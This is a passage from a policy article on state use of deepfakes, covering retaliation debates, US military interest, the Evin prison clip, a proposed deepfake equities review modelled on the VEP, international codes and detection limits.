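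The technology executive, who favoured a "no-first-use policy", and a military leader from outside the United States both supported answering deepfakes in kind. By their reasoning, Ukraine could have responded to the Zelenskyy video with a large number of fakes of Putin. Byman and Subrahmanian had advised democracies against this in the 2023 brief. The CSIS study reports the idea but warns that it might poison the internet for billions of ordinary users. Two months later, in Lawfare, the three authors narrowed it to clearly labelled deepfakes that teach people how easy such videos are to make.

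The 2023 advice is more convincing. Retaliation deters only if it hurts the other side, and a dictatorship has less to fear from an exchange of fakes if, as the brief argues, false information does more harm to democracies. The victim also has to know whom to punish. A fake of Putin surrendering appeared on the same day as the Zelenskyy video, before anyone had established who made the Zelenskyy video. The former White House lawyer preferred to discredit Russian deepfakes early and use cyber tools against the people spreading them.

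Using deepfakes for education is the easiest exception to defend because a clearly labeled fake deceives nobody, which also means it is barely an exception to a rule against deception. The remaining danger is that someone copies the video and cuts off the label.

### The case for a flat ban

A government could avoid these judgements by promising never to use deepfakes. The promise would have some value even if the government had no plans to make any. A state that admits to approving certain fakes adds to the liar's dividend, because outsiders cannot check which recordings are its work. A state that allows a few exceptions may also come to allow more. One American military leader told Byman, Linna and Subrahmanian that presidents think a lot about precedent while their subordinates, who would propose the operations, focus on objectives.

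Chris Meserole, who co-wrote the Brookings brief, came close to this position in The Intercept's *U.S. Special Forces Want to Use Deepfakes for Psy-Ops* (2023). He said that deepfakes cast doubt on all content, real or synthetic, and that the Pentagon should not answer disinformation with more of it. But he added that any use in targeted operations should be subject to review and oversight, which is less than a ban. Max Rizzuto of DFRLab told the same outlet that deepfakes had more in common with debates about nuclear non-proliferation than with ordinary content moderation.

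Byman, Linna and Subrahmanian see the appeal of a pledge not to use deepfakes, but they think governments will find deepfakes too attractive to give up. Officials with the best motives may still overlook the long-term effects, so a government needs rules and a way to apply them. The vaccination case supports the prediction that governments will use deepfakes, but it does not show that any given deepfake would be justified. An agency that would break a ban might also evade a review.

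Tramazzo would limit the use of deepfakes to armed conflict. In his Modern War Institute article, he argues that in peacetime the damage to American credibility outweighs any benefit, but that the United States should develop deepfakes for battlefield deception, where they could protect troops on the move and even save lives. This rule is simpler than the seven questions, and it would exclude the election and stock market fakes.

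But his examples show how a wartime exception could spread. Fakes of jihadist leaders meant to deter recruits would have to circulate on the open internet, where recruits look. He also imagines that Zelenskyy dies and, with his prior consent, deepfakes of him keep appearing in the news to comment on the war and congratulate his soldiers. That would deceive the Ukrainian public as well as Russia, and all six CSIS interviewees opposed governments misleading their own people.

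### What American forces have sought

In October 2022 US Special Operations Command (SOCOM), which oversees the country's most secretive missions, added deepfakes to a list of technologies it wanted to acquire. It hoped to use them to "generate messages and influence operations via non-traditional channels". The CSIS study describes the procurement documents as leaked, but Tramazzo notes that they were a publicly available request for bids. They show that SOCOM was interested in deepfakes, but not that it used them.

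According to The Intercept, Pentagon contractors had already used a simpler kind of fake, giving AI-generated faces to sham Twitter accounts in a propaganda campaign. The campaign spread a claim that Iran was stealing the organs of Afghan civilians. The Intercept does not count the faces as deepfakes, although they were synthetic images that passed for photographs of real people.

In April 2024 a soldier at Fort Liberty in North Carolina demonstrated Ghost Machine, which runs on a gaming laptop and clones a voice from a sample. Instructors use it for training, but Nextgov's *How Army special operators use deepfakes and drones to train* (2024) lists possible wartime uses such as luring enemies into traps and encouraging them to defect. Biddle's *Pentagon Document* (2025) reported that the United States wanted machine-learning technology for AI-generated propaganda campaigns overseas. Tucker's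 *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (2026) reported that in August 2026 a special operations leader warned that AI deception endangers American forces. None of these reports shows American forces deceiving an enemy with a fake video or a cloned voice.

### The Evin prison video

Israel's foreign minister, Gideon Saar, has shared a likely deepfake, knowingly or not. On 23 June 2025, during the twelve-day war, Israel bombed Evin prison in Tehran, where Iran holds many political prisoners. Saar posted a grainy six-second clip of the entrance exploding, with the words "Viva la libertad, carajo!" ("Long live freedom, damn it!"). The *New York Times*, the BBC and the German broadcaster ARD featured or referred to the clip, and later removed it.

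The clip was probably fake, although the strike was real. DW's *Fact check* (2025) matched it to a photograph of the gate that was at least two years old, including the missing tiles. The shrubs in the clip were bare, although it was June and genuine pictures showed them in leaf. Hany Farid said heavy compression made the clip hard to analyse, but he thought someone had most likely fed the photograph into an AI video generator.

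It is less certain who made the clip. *We Say You Want a Revolution* (Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues, 2025), an investigation by the Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto, traced it to a network of more than 50 fake X accounts that were urging Iranians to revolt. One of them posted it at 12:05 p.m. Tehran time, while the bombing continued. Almost all the accounts were created in 2023, but they had published 99.5% of their posts since January 2025. The investigators thought the most likely operator was an Israeli agency or a contractor working closely with one. They thought American responsibility was less likely, and could not prove either explanation.

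The timing is Fittarelli and colleagues' best evidence, but it is not conclusive. The first bombs fell at 11:17, which left 48 minutes to animate an old photograph, and they concede that a professional group could conceivably have worked that fast without advance notice. They also count Saar's post against the American hypothesis, but that is weaker evidence because major news organisations fell for the clip too.

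Some of the CSIS interviewees would also allow deepfakes that depict something true. A retired general from outside the United States thought such a fake justified if it prevented something worse and was "based on the truth". Some interviewees were comfortable with a fake picture of a burial pit if there was strong evidence of killings but anyone who filmed them would be in danger. Byman, Linna and Subrahmanian ask how the government would know that its picture was accurate, and whether people who learned it was fake would conclude that the real graves did not exist.

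The Evin clip depicted a real attack but misled people about it by showing a clean, precise blast at the gate. *Iran-Israel AI War Propaganda Is a Warning to the World* (Alimardani and Gregory, 2025) reports that the attack killed residents and commuters nearby, relatives visiting the prison and some of the prisoners. Iranian authorities put the death toll at 80. Genuine footage was also available, as a real video of the aftermath appeared on X a minute after the fake. Whoever fakes a real event has to invent the details, and can choose flattering ones. The CSIS study suggests an openly labelled reconstruction as an alternative, which would at least tell viewers that someone had chosen the details.

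The clip did well with foreign newsrooms but badly with its apparent target. Starting at 12:36, 18 minutes after the last strike, the network posted messages telling people in Tehran to go and free the prisoners and assuring them that the area was safe. Most of these posts got almost no response, and Iranian security forces took control of the prison that afternoon. Anyone who believed the posts could have walked into a bombed building or a line of armed guards.

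In August the same network shared an AI-generated video of three well-known Iranian singers performing a protest anthem, with new lyrics that called for revolution. All three live in Iran and have served time in prison for supporting earlier protests, and a court had sentenced one of them, Toomaj Salehi, to death. The video had only 466 views on YouTube when Fittarelli and colleagues published their findings, but it put the singers at risk of punishment for lyrics they never sang.

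## Who would decide, and what other safeguards do the authors propose?

Byman and colleagues do not want the agency that proposes a deepfake to decide alone whether to release it. Their model is the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), the American procedure for handling newly found software flaws. When an agency finds a "zero-day", a flaw the software's maker does not yet know about, it can keep the flaw secret and use it to break into an adversary's computers, or it can tell the maker, who can then fix the flaw for everyone. "Equities" are the stakes different agencies have in this choice.

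### How the VEP works

The rules are in the U.S. government's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), a charter that favours disclosure unless the government has an overriding interest in using the flaw. Byman, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *The Case for a Deepfake Equities Process*, illustrate the procedure with an imaginary flaw in Microsoft Word that the FBI finds:

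1. The FBI reports the flaw to the VEP secretariat, which the National Security Agency (NSA) typically manages.
2. Within one business day, the secretariat notifies its contacts at the ten participating agencies.
3. Any agency with an interest in the flaw claims a stake. It has five days to do so, according to Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*.
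4. If the agencies disagree, their representatives on the Equities Review Board try to reach a consensus.
5. If they can't, the board decides by majority vote.
6. An agency that loses the vote may appeal to the National Security Council (NSC) at the White House.

In the example, the NSA wants to use a flaw in Microsoft Word against an Iranian drone factory. But the Pentagon also uses Word, and the Iranians could turn the flaw against the Pentagon if they discovered the attack, so the board might tell Microsoft about the flaw. It might instead keep the flaw secret if the target were the internal networks of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and there was intelligence about imminent attacks. When the board keeps a flaw secret, it reconsiders the decision every year.

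Byman, Gao and colleagues admit that the VEP's actual workings are "murky", and that much of what outsiders know comes from the 2017 charter.

### Three versions of the proposal

The January 2023 brief only sketches a Deepfakes Equities Process. Every affected office would have a say, but the brief names no members or chair and does not explain who would settle a disagreement.

The Lawfare article of May 2023 proposes that any part of the government that wanted to use a deepfake be required to submit it for review. The Defense Department and the NSA would take part, and the Justice Department would check that the plan was legal. The Treasury might consider the effect on financial markets, and the Commerce Department the reaction of social media companies. Pollsters with security clearances might estimate how the American or foreign public would respond.

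By March 2024 the proposal had become a "deepfake equities commission", a White House working group chaired by an NSC senior director. The CSIS study gives one seat each to the departments of Defense, Justice, State and Treasury and to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the intelligence agencies. It suggests adding someone from civil society, with a security clearance, to represent the public. The proposal no longer includes the Commerce Department or pollsters. The president would have to approve any recommendation to use a deepfake.

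The study allows two exceptions to presidential approval. Officials might later agree on categories of deepfake that need no individual approval, and the president might delegate the decision to the secretary of defense during a conflict. The second exception is large because the authors expect officials to be most tempted to use deepfakes during war. In their Lawfare article of May 2024, Byman, Linna and Subrahmanian do not mention presidential approval and leave the decision to the group.

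That article gives the best argument for the civil society seat. Suppose security agencies want to discredit a dictator with a fake showing him repressing a minority. A group that works on voting integrity might point out that members of that minority in the United States would fear for their relatives and lobby the government on the basis of a lie. A health organisation might warn that a leak would make people less willing to trust official advice on vaccines. No security agency is responsible for either problem. But one person could hardly speak for every such interest, and secrecy would prevent that person from seeking outside advice.

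### The Putin video under review

Byman, Gao and colleagues apply the process to a hypothetical case resembling Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. In this scenario, the American military proposes a deepfake before the invasion. It would show Putin bragging that he can make his people believe Nazis run Ukraine and that he cares little about massive Russian casualties. The aim is to make Russians unhappier with the war.

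The article lists several objections without assigning them to particular agencies. The table combines these objections with the responsibilities of the members in the 2023 and 2024 versions. The entries for Justice, Treasury and Commerce are inferences from what those departments do.

| Participant | Likely position |
|---|---|
| Defense | Proposes the video, though some officials may prefer to wait until the war has begun, when it would have more impact |
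| National Intelligence | Doubts that the video would turn Russians against Putin, and fears that Russia could trace it |
| State | Warns that people would then disbelieve genuine American footage of Russian atrocities |
| Justice | Asks what law permits a fake of a foreign president in peacetime |
| Treasury | Fears that markets would react to apparent confirmation of an invasion |
| Commerce (2023 only) | Expects social media companies to cooperate less if the government uses them to deceive their users |
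| Pollsters (2023 only) | Estimate how many Russians would change their minds, and how Americans would react |
| Civil society (2024 only) | Objects that the video would mislead Americans too |

The State Department's objection is probably the most serious. A government trying to warn the world about an invasion needs people to believe its evidence, and this video would risk that credibility for an uncertain gain. The Justice Department might object less than expected, because a similar fake would likely count as lawful propaganda, according to the CSIS study.

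An objection about timing could also weaken the review if it delays the decision until the war begins. By then, the president might have delegated it to the secretary of defense, whose department proposed the video.

Speed is another difficulty. Byman, Gao and colleagues write that deepfakes appeal partly because they let officials respond to events in near-real time. A review on the VEP's timetable could take a week or more. The delay would rule out many hasty fakes, which may be a good thing, but would also give agencies a reason to press for the pre-approved categories.

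### Where the comparison with software breaks down

Byman and colleagues acknowledge that deepfakes differ from software flaws in several ways. Agencies create deepfakes rather than discovering them. Microsoft would be glad to hear about a flaw in Word, but a social media company would take down a deepfake it detected. Almost anyone can retaliate with a deepfake of their own, and a deepfake can mislead the public at home.

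The lack of a remedy matters most. When the VEP board discloses a flaw, the vendor can repair it, which makes the Pentagon's own computers safer, so some agencies on the board gain when others give up a weapon. The White House added more help with repairs in July 2026, when it launched a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle. Gold Eagle collects reports of flaws and coordinates the fixes, but it cannot order companies to make them (SC Media, *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination*, 2026).

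Rejecting a proposed deepfake doesn't stop adversaries from making their own or make the public harder to fool. Its benefit is preserving the government's credibility, which matters to every agency but which no single agency is responsible for protecting. The deepfake commission would therefore have weaker built-in opposition than the VEP board, and would rely more on its civil society member and its presumption against using deepfakes.

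A mistaken approval of a deepfake is also harder to reverse than a decision to keep a software flaw secret, because a government cannot take back a deepfake that has already spread. The US government disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal year 2023, including ten that the board had chosen to keep secret in earlier years, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*.

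### Can a secret review restrain its own members?

The VEP's history gives reasons for doubt. The government created it in 2010, but agencies did not follow it for the first three years. Michael Daniel, a former cybersecurity adviser to President Obama, told Zero Day that only the NSA was reviewing flaws, and that its reviews did not reach the NSC. The government kept the process secret until 2014 and released the charter in 2016 only after a lawsuit.

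Agencies can skip the board's review for a flaw that they bought under a non-disclosure agreement or received from a foreign government under a similar arrangement. A deepfake process could have the same gap if an agency shared a video made by a contractor or an ally. One military leader whom Byman, Linna and Subrahmanian interviewed suggested a better test. He thought that who endorsed a deepfake mattered more than who created it.

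The government has said it discloses more than 90% of the flaws that go through review. Nobody outside the government can check this, because it does not publish the total or the number it keeps secret. An aide to Senator Ron Wyden told Zero Day that the public also does not know how often agencies that want to use flaws outvote those that want to fix them. Congress has written only the reporting requirements into law, so any administration can change the rest.

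The model may be out of date. Healey and Daniel (2026) argue in *After the Flood* that the process needs to change because people will soon be using AI to find far more flaws.

The VEP still has some use, since the ten reversals show that a decision to keep a flaw can be reversed. But its history also shows that agencies can ignore a procedure for years if nobody outside is watching. Byman, Linna and Subrahmanian want the deepfake process to be public even when individual cases are classified. Publishing results would be awkward, though, because announcing that a government had approved three deepfakes would add to the liar's dividend, while announcing that it had disclosed 39 software flaws harms no one. Confidential reports to the intelligence committees in Congress would avoid this problem, though Wyden's office considers even the classified VEP reports insufficient for proper oversight.

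The CIA might not have to consult the commission. Before a covert action, the president signs a "finding" that authorises it. The former White House lawyer in the CSIS interviews said that if a finding was already in place, "the CIA alone would decide" whether to use deepfakes. A retired American military leader thought that a deepfake of a national leader would need the president's approval under a finding. These views are compatible if a broad finding, signed years earlier for a whole campaign, counts as approval. The commission would then have no control over some of the most sensitive cases unless its rules required separate approval for each deepfake. The CSIS study does not discuss how its proposal would fit with existing findings.

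As of December 2026, no government is publicly known to have adopted a Deepfakes Equities Process. One could exist in secret, since the VEP existed for four years before the US government acknowledged it. According to a UK government case study, the Home Office, several other departments and the Alan Turing Institute have set up a related framework for testing deepfake detectors, but it deals with fakes made by others, not the government's own.

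### A code of conduct between governments

Because a national review restrains only the government that adopts it, the 2023 brief also suggests an international agreement or code of conduct on governments' use of deepfakes, perhaps under the United Nations. Byman and colleagues expect states that already use deepfakes to be unenthusiastic, but think even they might accept limits on deepfakes that could disrupt industry or health care.

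"Deepfakes and International Conflict" cites the Council of Europe's 2001 Convention on Cybercrime, known as the Budapest Convention, as a precedent for a code of conduct, though it calls the convention "flawed and imperfect". The convention helps countries exchange information in criminal investigations. It is a poor fit here because a government that approves a deepfake is unlikely to help foreign police investigate it. A code of conduct would have to limit what governments themselves do, and other governments would need a way to tell when one had broken it. They might not know whom to blame, as with the Zelenskyy video.

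The United Nations has since produced a cybercrime treaty of its own, which governments signed in Hanoi in 2025. Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’* reports that Russia initiated the treaty and wanted it to cover "extremism", "subversion" and "discrediting the authorities", but that the final text deals with hacking and fraud. The treaty does not set rules for governments' own deepfakes.

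The UN Cybercrime Convention has made slow progress. In February 2026 it had 74 signatories but none of the 40 ratifications it needs to enter into force, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on security policy. By October 95 countries had signed, a Russian official said in Sputnik Việt Nam's *95 quốc gia đã ký Công ước LHQ về tội phạm mạng* (2026). Members have not agreed on how outside groups may take part in their meetings, according to Anjum and Abdalla's *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (2026).

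In January 2027 a UN meeting will consider whether to negotiate an additional protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention. Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, sees this as another opening for Russia's efforts to control information. A deepfake code negotiated at the UN would carry a similar risk, because governments that want to ban material that "discredits the authorities" could use a rule against fakes to suppress genuine recordings. A short agreement among democracies, or a narrow ban on fakes that disrupt hospitals, would be harder for those governments to misuse.

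### Proving that a recording is genuine

The brief's defensive advice is mainly about authentication. Byman and colleagues want security agencies to be able to establish a recording's provenance (where it came from and how anyone has changed it) and its chain of custody (who has handled it since). In one common method, the camera or the issuing office adds a digital signature to the file. If anyone later alters the file, the signature no longer matches.

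Signing videos works best for official statements. A president's office can sign every video it releases, and viewers can learn to distrust any that lack a signature. Signing helps much less with footage from a war zone, because most genuine phone videos are unsigned too. A signature also identifies the source but doesn't show that the source is honest. An official signature on the photograph of the Minab graves would have done little to persuade Iranians who already distrusted their government.

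"Deepfakes and International Conflict" suggests verifying orders during an operation with codes that arrive separately. A commander might give an order by video and send a code by radio, and the soldiers would act only if the code was right. A forger would then need to fake the video and also steal the code or break into the second channel. This is a strong defence against false orders and lets soldiers trust real ones. But it can't help a government judge a leaked recording of a foreign leader, because the foreign government would not share its codes.

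In those cases, Byman and colleagues advise analysts to slow down and be especially suspicious of information from a single source. They suggest that journalists state how confident they are in a judgement, as intelligence reports do. This might have helped the newsrooms that featured the Evin prison clip. They also acknowledge that waiting is risky, since less careful people will speak in the meantime and more of the public may come to believe the fake.

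Governments can save some of that time by warning the public in advance, as Ukraine did before the Zelenskyy video. This works when they can guess what the fake will show, but it is much less practical against a flood of different fakes, as in the 2026 war with Iran.

Byman's March 2026 essay in *Foreign Policy* puts more weight on speed. It urges the United States and Israel to debunk deepfakes in near real time, and democratic governments to assign more people to the work and push technology companies to do the same. It also proposes that companies tell governments how foreign states are manipulating their platforms, and that intelligence agencies warn companies about planned deepfakes. Universities already offer journalists free help with detection.

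Byman says this will be difficult because governments often lack the private sector's expertise, and social media companies own the networks on which the fakes spread. He adds that American officials now work with those companies less than they used to, partly because critics accused officials of "jawboning", or pressing companies to remove lawful speech, and that many of the companies' safety teams concentrate on complying with regulations.

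A government that used deepfakes itself would make this cooperation even harder, because it would be asking companies to remove foreign fakes while hiding its own on the same platforms. The Commerce Department was supposed to raise this problem in the 2023 version of the review.

### Can detectors keep up?

In 2023 Byman and colleagues described several ways for software to spot a deepfake. It can check for location data that the forger forgot to change, odd borders between the face and the background, or mouth movements that don't match the sound. Some of these methods worked well at the time, but Byman and colleagues expected them to fail eventually. A forger can use a new detector as the discriminator when training a GAN, and keep training until the generator gets past it. Each improvement in detection can therefore improve the next fakes. They warn that detection may one day become impossible,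 or too slow to use at scale.

The Lawfare article of May 2024, which shares two authors with the brief, sounds much more optimistic about detection. It describes detection techniques as in their infancy but "improving by leaps and bounds", and predicts that they will get better in the coming years.

The two statements can be reconciled. The brief is about defenders who must judge a new fake with the detectors they have, while the 2024 article warns governments that later technology may expose a fake they release today. A forger can adapt the next video to a new detector but cannot change one that is already public. If both are right, detectors will often come too late to help in a crisis but still be able to expose a democratic government's fake years later and embarrass it. This would no longer hold if fakes became good enough to leave no traces.

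People cannot make up for weak detectors by looking more carefully. CSIS's *Crossing the Deepfake Rubicon* (2024) tested whether nearly 1,300 North Americans could tell real images, audio and video from AI-generated ones. They were right 51.2% of the time, about the same as guessing. They did a little better on videos with sound (55%) and worse when the speech was in a language they did not know well. This is a particular problem in international conflicts, where much of the footage is in a foreign language. The fakes in the test were also made with older tools than today's.

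Automated checks have not been enough to identify fakes in recent wars. Grok's verdicts on the Netanyahu videos added to the confusion, and the best evidence against the Evin clip came from comparing it with other pictures. In his essay, Byman reports that American agencies, including the NSA and the Defense Department, had invested in detection but could not curb the spread of fakes about Iran.

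*The Deepfakes We Missed* (2026) argues that researchers built their detectors for a threat that never arrived. If so, a detector's good score on a standard collection of fakes is weak evidence that it would catch one made to fool a particular general. The British framework is meant to provide better evidence by testing leading detectors against real cases of abuse, fraud and impersonation. The UK government's *Government leads global fight against deepfake threats* says the results will show where the gaps are and help set standards for industry, but it does not list military deception among the threats.
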